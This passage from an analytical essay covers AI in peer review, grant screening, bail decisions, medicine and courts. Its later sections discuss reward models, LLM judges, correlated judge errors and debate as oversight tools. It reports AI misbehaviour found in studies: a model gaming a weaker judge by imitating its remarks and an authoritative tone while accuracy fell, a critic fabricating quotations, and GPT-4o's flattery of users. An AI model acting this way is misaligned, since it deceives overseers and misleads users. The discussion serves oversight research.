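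Diversity also depends on how developers build the reviewer. *ScholarPeer* (2026) presents a system in which several AI agents search the literature and question a paper along different paths. The system scored 0.31 on a measure of review diversity, compared with 0.43 for human committees and 0.01 to 0.02 for models fine-tuned to write reviews. An organiser who wants AI reviewers to disagree can evidently get closer to human variety, though some of that variety is noise.

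### Points that people miss

AI reviewers also find real problems that people overlook. In the *Nature*-family study, 26 percent of the AI criticisms appeared in no human report, and the scientists judged 82 percent of these correct. They were somewhat less likely than the other AI criticisms to be highly significant. Kim and colleagues, who ran the ICML trial, mention an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a deliberately inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could identify some flaws.

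An editor would therefore gain from adding an AI report to three human ones, but would lose much by replacing all three. Together, the three AI models made only 46 percent of the criticisms that the human referees made. The models covered most of the same parts of each paper, so an editor who skimmed the reports might not notice the missing criticisms. Replacing only one referee barely reduced the panel's diversity.

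The AAAI survey had similar results. Among committee members, 47 percent agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

### Do editors decide differently?

Of the AAAI committee members who answered a question about whether the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, 13.8 percent said it had and 55.6 percent said it had not. Most of them were ordinary referees. Only 12 of the survey responses about AI reviews came from area chairs, too few to show how the people closest to the decision used the AI reviews. There was no comparison group because every paper received an AI review.

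Indirect evidence comes from 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both human-written and AI-written reviews. When an accepted paper and a rejected paper are picked at random, the accepted one has the higher average human score 82 percent of the time and the higher average AI score 71 percent of the time. Area chairs may have trusted the human reviews more, or human reviewers may have judged the papers better. The gap could also arise because most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of three scores varies less by chance than a single score.

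### Screening out proposals before a referee reads them

The la Caixa Foundation, a large Spanish charity, uses prediction to save its referees' time. Its health programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funds roughly one in twenty. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, describe the procedure:

1. Three language models, which the foundation trained on earlier proposals and their referees' scores, each place a new proposal in a bottom, middle or top class.
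2. The system flags the proposal if all three models put it in the bottom class.
3. Two experienced evaluators look at it briefly. If either has a reasonable doubt, it goes to the referees as usual.
4. If both agree with the models, the foundation rejects the proposal without a full review.

In 2022 the foundation ran this system in parallel with its normal process, so all 546 eligible proposals still went to referees. The models flagged 116, of which the evaluators would have kept 30 and rejected 86. One of those 86 won funding. Removing 86 proposals at random would have eliminated about four funded projects, so the screen was better than chance but still made a serious mistake.

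The project it would have lost is a real counterpart to paper B. Its description was unlike those of most successful proposals, and its referees gave mixed reviews because they worried that its impact was too local. The foundation funded it after the final interviews, which it would not have reached under the new system. The evaluators also rejected a second project that later won funding. The models had not flagged that one, so hurried people made the same kind of error.

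When the foundation used the system for real in 2023, the models flagged 98 of 493 proposals. The evaluators rescued 35, none of which won funding, and confirmed the rejection of the other 63. That they rescued more than a third suggests they did not simply approve the models' choices. After the trial, the evaluators had warned that knowing about the flag might influence them. The foundation kept telling them which proposals were flagged, because otherwise they would have to review every proposal fully, but it reminded them that discarding a good proposal is much worse than sending a weak one to referees.

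The British funder CRANE, a network supported by the public agency UK Research and Innovation, went further and used AI to reject half of the proposals in a cybersecurity call before any person read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After academics protested, the network agreed to reassess all the applications, Times Higher Education reported in *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). In *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), the European Research Council takes almost the opposite position and forbids referees even to use an AI summary as a substitute for reading a proposal in full.

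Screening also gives applicants a reason to tailor their writing to the model. Baumann's team asked a language model to rewrite papers without improving the science, and AI reviewers scored the rewritten versions 0.45 points higher on average.

### When models learn from earlier predictions

A funder can easily measure whether a model agrees with its past choices. Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test on more than 200 applications in which AI was as good as generalist reviewers at identifying the ones the funder eventually supported. But as with Prometea, agreement with past choices doesn't show that those choices were right, and nobody knows what the rejected projects would have achieved.

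Repeated training may also narrow a model's judgments, as the fifth premise predicts. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), models trained on AI-written reviews gave more similar ratings and wrote less varied reports. The experiments covered only two rounds of training and one family of models, and the paper notes that more varied reviews are not necessarily better.

La Caixa's screening could develop a similar problem. The foundation retrains its models every year, and Carbonell Cortés and her colleagues expect the new data to include proposals that the screen removed, labelled as bottom class even though no referee scored them. In 2022 every proposal still had a full review, so the foundation could see that it would have lost a good project. It has no such check on the 63 proposals it removed in 2023. To find out how many good projects it is losing now, it would have to send some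 of the rejected proposals to referees.

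## What algorithmic advice does to human judgment in bail and medicine

Evaluators at the la Caixa Foundation reinstated more than a third of the proposals that its models had flagged for rejection. Bail judges and doctors are also free to refuse machine advice, and researchers have measured how often they refuse it. Their tools predict or detect things such as missed court hearings, new arrests and bowel growths, but do not forecast a superior's decision.

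Studies of these tools therefore only partly test the third premise, that machine output displaces human reasoning. They can show how often people change their answers to match a machine's, whether the advice protects them from blame, and whether they get worse at working alone. They are less useful for assessing the harm of deference, because an accurate prediction that a defendant will miss a hearing, unlike a forecast of a superior's vote, bears directly on what the bail judge must decide.

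### Three explanations for agreement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Loss of skill means that people perform worse without the machine than they did before they started using it. Reasonable reliance is following an adviser who is right more often than you are. All three can occur with the same high rate of agreement between people and machines.

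Suppose a doctor working alone misreads 20 scans in every 100, and a machine misreads 10. If she always follows the machine, she halves her errors, even though she would have read six of the machine's ten misread scans correctly by herself. Those six mistakes alone don't prove automation bias, because she couldn't know in advance which six they were. They would prove it if a quick look at the scan would have exposed the error and she didn't look. If the hospital switches the machine off a year later and she then misreads 25 scans in every 100, she has lost skill.

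Researchers need to know when the advice was wrong to tell bias from reasonable reliance. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), an experiment on reporting illegal online content, analyses the trials with correct AI advice separately. Courts and hospitals can rarely separate cases this way because they often never find out which advice was wrong.

### A risk score in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age, current charge and criminal history to rate the risk of a missed hearing and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a raised risk of violence. A second formula combines the ratings with local policy to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail.

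From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers showed the commissioner the score and the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from this experiment. Commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation 69.9 percent of the time when they could not see it and 75.5 percent when they could, so seeing it removed about one disagreement in five. The overall rate of cash bail stayed at about 25 percent, so the advice changed which defendants had to pay bail more than it changed the number who did.

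Errors are harder to count than agreements, because nobody can observe how a person who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Commissioners make an error when they demand cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or release someone who then misses a hearing or commits a crime. Random assignment still allows a comparison of errors between the two groups, because both should contain about the same share of people who would miss a hearing if released. If more people in one group are released and then miss a hearing, the commissioners in that group must have demanded cash bail from fewer of the people who would have missed one.

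Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the commissioners' error rate. The algorithm recommended cash bail for about 36 percent of people, and the researchers estimated that following it in every case would have led to more unnecessary bail than the commissioners' decisions did. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model that is now old, and it too was harsher than the commissioners.

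The average may hide opposite effects on different groups. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women at every risk level and stricter for men with high scores.

The final results, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), showed somewhat larger effects in some risky cases. People who scored 5 for new crime got a signature bond in 58 percent of hearings where the court wasn't given the score and 45 percent where it was. Yet among everyone in the trial, 28 percent of people whose scores were given to the court committed a new offence before their cases ended, compared with 27 percent of the others, a difference well within chance.

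Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of those arrested. If the second reason is right, even perfect advice could have done little good. The trial therefore can't show much about whether good advice improves decisions, but it does fairly test whether officials defer to a machine, and they did so only modestly.

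The trial could still have missed a slower effect. If commissioners learned from the score which facts to look at, they could have applied that lesson in hearings without it, and both groups would have changed together. Bail hearings also don't produce reasoned opinions that an appeal court could study, so the trial recorded changes in commissioners' decisions but not in their reasoning.

### When the law recommends an answer

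A change in Kentucky law makes it possible to separate the effect of a prediction from that of a recommendation. Court officers were already telling judges by phone whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate, but did not change how risk was calculated. Albright (2025) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that if advice works only by informing judges, the recommendation should have had no effect, because they already had the information.

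The law had a large effect. Albright used about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013 to compare low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, for which the law made no recommendation. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent. Part of the rise may have come from judges who had ignored the risk ratings before the law required judges to consider them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased the share of lenient decisions in cases just below the high-risk line by 30 to 40 percent, from about 16 percent to 21 or 22 percent.

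Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shields judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. Officials can also be blamed for departing from algorithmic advice. After a man released on low bail killed people, a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. The Kentucky results fit Albright's account but don't prove it, since some judges may have thought they should respect the legislature's advice.

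The judges still kept a good deal of independence. To override the recommendation, they only had to give the court officer a reason, even one as short as "flight risk". They demanded money or ordered detention in about half of the cases where the law advised against it. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the same reform, told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways", and more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016. This independence was not always desirable. The Intercept also cites a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black.

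A forecast of a higher court's decision could have a stronger and longer-lasting effect than the score Kentucky's judges saw. No legislature needs to turn the forecast into a recommendation, because a judge who sees a 90 percent chance of reversal knows which ruling is safer. As Roberts feared, the judge may need courage to choose the other. Kentucky's judges faced no penalty for ignoring the score, but a higher court can reverse a judge who ignores an accurate forecast.

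Judges can also cite a score that did not persuade them. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, reports that they invoked scores selectively to justify punitive pretrial conditions. A higher court that believed such an explanation would overestimate the score's influence and would not learn the judge's real reason.

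### When judges should have deferred more

Some judges would make fewer mistakes if they followed an algorithm's advice more often. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* summarises a study in which bail judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 percent of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. Although the judges had information that the algorithm did not use, including details of the charges and signs of mental illness, 90 percent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

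In Dane County, the tool's recommendations alone would have done worse than the commissioners. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they covered different courts and tools and measured performance differently. But they show that how often judges override a tool isn't a measure of good judgment, since a judge who rejects a third of its recommendations may be correcting a harsh formula or ignoring a good one.

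*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on bail, sentencing and parole and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This counts against a strong version of the third premise, in which judges adopt whatever a machine recommends. However, most of the tools produced simple scores, which give a busy judge much less to copy than a fluent written argument from a language model.

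### Doctors working without AI again

During a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they look. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

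Four Polish centres introduced this software at the end of 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. It leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after AI arrived, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

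Before, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The comparison was not random, though, and several other things changed between the two periods:

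- Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully.
- Detection fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates. Unusually high rates tend to drift back towards the average without any cause.
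- The periods covered different seasons, and the study has no record of how long doctors spent examining each bowel.

The doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 examinations both before and after. If they did lose some skill, they seem to have missed mainly less dangerous growths.

In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. This was higher than their rate without AI in the same period, but lower than their rate before AI was introduced. The doctors may have lost skill, with the software making up for part of the loss. A change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection both with and without AI, while the software still helped a little.

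The doctors may also have lost attention rather than skill, since three months is a short time in which to forget how to recognise an adenoma after decades of practice. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who come to rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused without it, and they mention an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. Lost attention would probably be easier to recover than lost knowledge, but either would be equally bad for a patient examined without AI.

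Other studies have not found the same fall. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a single centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and followed its doctors from 2021 to 2023. Detection without AI held steady. The study was longer than the Polish one and planned in advance, but it was also observational, and one centre's practices may be unusual. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues even found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than those who had trained without it, though the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

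On this evidence, loss of skill is a plausible risk but not a firmly established one. It matters for the wider argument because automation bias affects only decisions made with the machine, whereas intermediate decision-makers who had lost skill could not give good independent judgments even if the final authority asked for them.

### Judges and law students with language models

Besides predicting, language models can draft, search and argue, and the first large trials of them in legal work report gains. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for cases in which the defendant never responds and the court may rule for the plaintiff. The model checks the file against a fixed list of legal requirements and gives a recommendation on each, with citations to the documents. In an experiment with 66 law students, the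 system cut errors by up to 62 percent and time by up to 34 percent on requirements that involve a lot of searching. The average gains were smaller.

The students made fewer errors, which suggests that their reliance on the model was mostly reasonable. A reader can check a cited answer in seconds, and whether a document is in the file has a definite answer. The experiment does not show how students would treat a confident recommendation on an open question of law, which a citation cannot settle.

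The largest experiment with sitting judges took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first got JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani case law and statutes, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third got only the general course. Judges in the first group used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those in the second.

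Court districts with more of these trained judges resolved more cases. For a district with a typical share of them, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of written judgments stayed about the same or improved slightly, even though more of the text appeared to come from AI.

None of these measures shows whether the judges still decided for themselves. A losing party may not appeal because the judgment is right, because it is better written, or because it matches what the higher court would decide. The chat logs are more informative, and show that trained judges used JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check. A judge who asks for help with a paragraph has usually decided what it should say, so the training may have protected independent judgment as well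 as saving time.

### Before, after or on request

Both bail tools gave their advice before the judge decided. This is the quickest arrangement, but once judges have seen the recommendation, nobody can tell what they would have decided without it. Even with random assignment, the Dane County researchers could estimate only the average effect of the score, not which decisions it had changed.

When advice is available on request, people can think before seeing it, but they don't have to. Before 2011, Kentucky judges could choose whether to use risk ratings, and Albright estimates that they used them in about 80 percent of cases. Judges in Pakistan could also choose when to consult JudgeGPT, and how often they did depended largely on their training. A court could instead decide when to show judges the advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that Dane County should show the score only when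 several risks were high, but this would have cut errors by just one percentage point.

The third arrangement is to record a person's judgment before showing them the advice. The ICLR feedback trial did roughly this with referees. Budzyń and colleagues suggest testing similar "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people think before they accept an answer, as a remedy for lost skill. The case for recording a first judgment still depends partly on arithmetic, because no trial with judges appears to have compared the three arrangements directly.

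Suppose a reviewer is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a machine is right in 85, and their errors are unrelated. The table compares a reviewer who always follows the machine with one who records an answer first.

| In 100 cases | Always follows the machine | Records an answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the reviewer works through alone | 0 | 100 |
| Answers that match the machine's | 100 | 71 |
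| Errors hidden among the matching answers | 15 | 3 |
| Visible disagreements | 0 | 29 |
| Machine errors among the disagreements | 0 | 12 |

The recorded answers reveal 29 disputed cases, which include 12 of the machine's 15 errors. If a supervisor settled all 29 correctly, 97 of the 100 final answers would be right. If the supervisor always sided with the machine, 85 would be right, and the reviewer's work would have been wasted. The benefit also shrinks if people and machines get the same hard cases wrong, because more of the errors are then in cases where their answers match.

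The main drawback is the extra time. The reviewer has to work through all 100 cases, and the supervisor has to examine 29 of them again. Much of the time the law students saved came from not having to search long files, and they would lose that saving if they had to search each file before seeing the model's answer. Where the model is nearly always right and mistakes do little harm, the extra work would be a poor use of a court's time.

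A first judgment is also less useful if the reviewer gives it little thought, as may happen when the reviewer knows the machine's answer is coming. If managers reward agreement with the machine, the reviewer has a reason to guess its answer, just as Prendergast's worker has a reason to guess the manager's opinion. A few sentences explaining the yes or no would also make the record more useful to the final authority.

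A court or hospital could reduce the burden by requiring a first judgment only in a random sample of cases, which would also serve as an audit of the machine. It is less certain that a sample would keep people in practice. Yuichi Mori, one of the Polish study's researchers, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". In the three months after they began using AI, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it. If they did lose skill, that much practice was not enough to prevent it.

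## AI evaluators trained to predict human verdicts

Bail scores and colonoscopy software estimate facts about defendants and patients. AI developers also train models to predict human verdicts, such as which of two AI answers a person would prefer. Developers can't pay people to read every answer a system produces during training, so they collect a limited number of human judgments, train a model to predict them, and use its predictions for the remaining answers.

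This comes close to the skateboard example, in which a prediction of the authority's decision replaces independent reasoning by the people below it. The main difference is that the model usually predicts the verdicts of hired raters, while the developer's own staff decide whether to release the system. The staff see scores that estimate what the raters would choose, and have to hope that the raters' standards match their own.

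### From comparisons to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early use of the method, which trained a system to summarise posts from the website Reddit:

1. A language model writes several summaries of a post.
2. A rater reads two of them and picks the better one.
3. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each summary a score, so that the summaries raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
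4. The first model practises on more posts, and training makes it more likely to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.

The scores rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that uses the logistic function to turn a difference in scores into a probability:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that only the difference between two scores matters, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. Equal scores give each option a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a large gap gives the higher-scoring option a near-certain chance.

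Suppose six of ten raters prefer answer A to answer B. The odds on A are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the fitted difference between the two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. A system that picks the answer with the higher score then chooses A every time, even though four in ten raters preferred B.

Developers often restrain the system. The Reddit project subtracted a penalty from the reward when the system's summaries drifted away from those of the original model. If β is the weight of that penalty, the system earns the most by choosing answers at these odds:

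odds of A over B = original odds × e^(score difference / β)

Suppose the original model writes A and B equally often. If β is 1, the trained system picks A at odds of 1.5 to 1, the same as the raters' split. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. In this example, a developer who weakens the penalty to get higher scores also almost eliminates the answer that the minority preferred.

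### What the score leaves out

The difference of 0.41 shows that the choice was close, but people who read only the system's answer never see it. The scores also leave out the raters' reasons. The four who chose B may have noticed a dangerous error in A that the other six missed. If so, an overseer who read their comments would reject A, but the reward model's scores reflect only that four of the ten raters chose B.

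The score also doesn't show who disagreed. Ten raters who all lean slightly towards A can produce the same split as six who are sure of A and four who are sure of B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that researchers cannot identify separate types of rater from comparisons of two answers, and need rankings of at least three. Some of the disagreement may also come from tired raters or unclear instructions.

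When there is a third answer, giving each answer a single score can overturn a majority. Suppose six raters rank the answers A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A. Six of the ten prefer A to B. But if every rater compares every pair, A wins 12 comparisons and B wins 14, because everyone prefers B to C. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that a fitted reward model ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule that adds up such wins, so B gets the highest score.

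B may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But no person weighed compromise against majority rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a reward model can act as a "hidden social welfare function", a rule, built into the fitting method, for combining different people's preferences.

### Why the score can rise while approval falls

A reward model is most reliable on answers like the ones raters compared. Training pushes the system towards whatever scores highest, including unusual answers that raters hardly ever saw. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt:

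| Answer | How often the original model writes it | How acceptable it really is | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 90% | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 60% | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 40% | 0.64 |

The reward model overrates the third answer because of some superficial feature. Since that answer is rare, the scores look sound in ordinary use. The penalty formula shows what happens as the developer trains harder against them:

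| Training pressure | Average predicted score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 74% |
| Light (β = 0.05) | 0.61 | 86% |
| Heavy (β = 0.005) | 0.63 | 55% |
| Always the highest score | 0.64 | 40% |

Light training helps because it moves the system from the mediocre second answer to the good first one, but heavy training moves it to the answer the reward model gets wrong. The predicted score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would think the system was steadily improving.

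The same pattern appeared with real people in the Reddit project. The researchers trained versions of the summariser under different amounts of pressure and asked raters to compare their summaries with human-written ones. Approval rose at first and then fell, and eventually people liked the higher-scoring summaries less. More detailed measurements followed in 2023, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they used a fixed reward model in place of human raters, so they are weaker evidence about human approval.

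Developers can collect fresh human judgments and retrain the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the decline, but each round of retraining brings a smaller gain.

A commercial case shows that approval data can also outweigh expert judgment. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

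Before OpenAI released the update, a small number of users tried it and seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response, then began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The testers' warning was easy to discount because they had not identified flattery as the problem. But they had formed their own opinion by using the model at length, and this gave the company a warning that its measurements had not provided.

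### Training against a language model judge

Developers increasingly use general language models as judges. They can ask such a model which answer a person would like, or whether an answer is correct. A judge asked about correctness is assessing the merits, so it could add a judgment of its own. But a system in training can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems using a weaker model as the judge. They kept the correct answers out of training so they could check the judge's verdicts against them. The scores the judge gave kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. The trained model had learned to write in an authoritative tone and to insert remarks that imitated the judge. Sixty percent of the way through training, nearly all of its solutions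 contained such remarks. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar gap on tasks that didn't involve mathematics. Systems trained against a small judge soon earned high scores from it, but their scores from a much stronger judge rose only a little.

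### Panels that make the same mistakes

Adding judges from other companies can correct one AI judge's mistakes only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when different companies had built them.

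A standard formula from survey statistics converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If a panel has n judges and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent votes nine models from seven families were worth. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 test items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

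The models all gave the same answer on 319 items, and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would be unanimously wrong only about 0.02 percent of the time. An overseer who treated nine matching verdicts as almost certainly correct would be making the same mistake as a supreme court that did not know its lower courts had copied one another.

Panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on this and two similar sets of questions. That comparison partly favours people, because the correct answer was whatever most people chose, and some of the questions were ambiguous. But the nine models were worth only about two votes on another test, where they had to pick the better of two answers and the correct choice did not depend on a poll.

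Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The table gives their results on 400 pairs of answers, where each judge had to pick the better answer.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
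| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel of the three leading models was the most accurate and the least independent. Adding weaker models brought in different errors, but the mixed panel was slightly less accurate. On 300 pairs about safety, where the strong models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3 percent correct against 68.0 percent for the top three. As with the courts, a better judge can be more useful than several independent ones, but only while it is better. Hossain and colleagues caution that the number of effective votes measures lost information and does not predict how often a majority will be right.

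### Debates and written critiques

Developers can also use AI to give a human judge better arguments. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find an error alone will recognise it when the opposing system points it out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, read three short turns from each side of a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI adviser that the researchers had told to defend one of the statements,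 and accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The debate group was still wrong more than 40 percent of the time, while guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time. It had also started with lower accuracy, which left more room for improvement. The comparison also put the single adviser at a disadvantage, because it had to argue for whichever statement it was given, true or false.

Combining independent judgments helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the human judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debates to 65.3 percent after them. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before they talked to one another and 62.2 percent afterwards.

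Debate was less reliable when models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation based on five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. One copy of the stronger model answered a coding or logic problem, and another decided whether to agree with the answer or criticise it. The critic helped in three pairings. In the other two, it was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to report what the critic said without checking it.

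A single written critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate. This is encouraging for human oversight because a person can read one critique much faster than a long exchange. However, the study had no human participants.

Kenton and colleagues found that a critic can also keep a judge's verdicts accurate for much longer during training. Their critic was a second copy of the system, rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when training used the correct answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters more than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

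However, training taught the critic to attack nearly everything, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, because only attacks were rewarded. The researchers had to limit the length of critiques because otherwise the critic won by overwhelming the judge with text. When they weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations. A human judge who received such critiques would get reasons to consider, but would have to check each one.

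### Separate models for separate groups

Predicting each group of raters separately also keeps disagreement visible. Suppose the six raters who chose A are doctors and the four who chose B are patients. A single reward model would score A 0.41 higher than B. Separate models for doctors and patients would show that the two groups want different answers, and an overseer could then ask why.

This depends on the developer knowing which groups matter and recording who belongs to them, since the comparisons alone may not reveal this information. A group model also provides no reasons, though the overseer can use it to identify whom to ask.

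Models may not imitate groups faithfully either. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gave language models the demographic profiles and COVID-19 beliefs of different kinds of people and asked the models to judge disputed factual claims after a debate. The models were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the corresponding people. The extra accuracy makes such models more useful as advisers on facts, but it also means they did not reproduce those people's judgments. A model that is better informed than a sceptical group could mislead an overseer who wants to know how that group would react.

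### Predicting what a person would think after hearing the arguments

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, combined prediction and argument in a 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*. One model, the predictor, estimates what a person will think about a question at the end of the process. A second model, the challenger, looks for arguments that would change that estimate. For a yes-or-no question, training might go like this:

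1. The predictor gives a 70 percent chance that the person will say yes.
2. The challenger earns a reward for finding an argument that moves the prediction as far as possible, in this case down to 40 percent.
3. It then finds a counterargument that moves the prediction up to 50 percent. After that, nothing it tries makes a difference.
4. The person reads both arguments and puts the chance of yes at 50 percent. Training penalises the predictor for its earlier estimates of 70 and 40 percent.

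After many such questions, the predictor should be able to start at 50 percent without seeing any arguments. Hubinger compares its prediction to the price in a prediction market that traders can no longer move. The challenger must try to win each step separately, because a challenger that planned ahead could earn more by releasing its evidence in small pieces.

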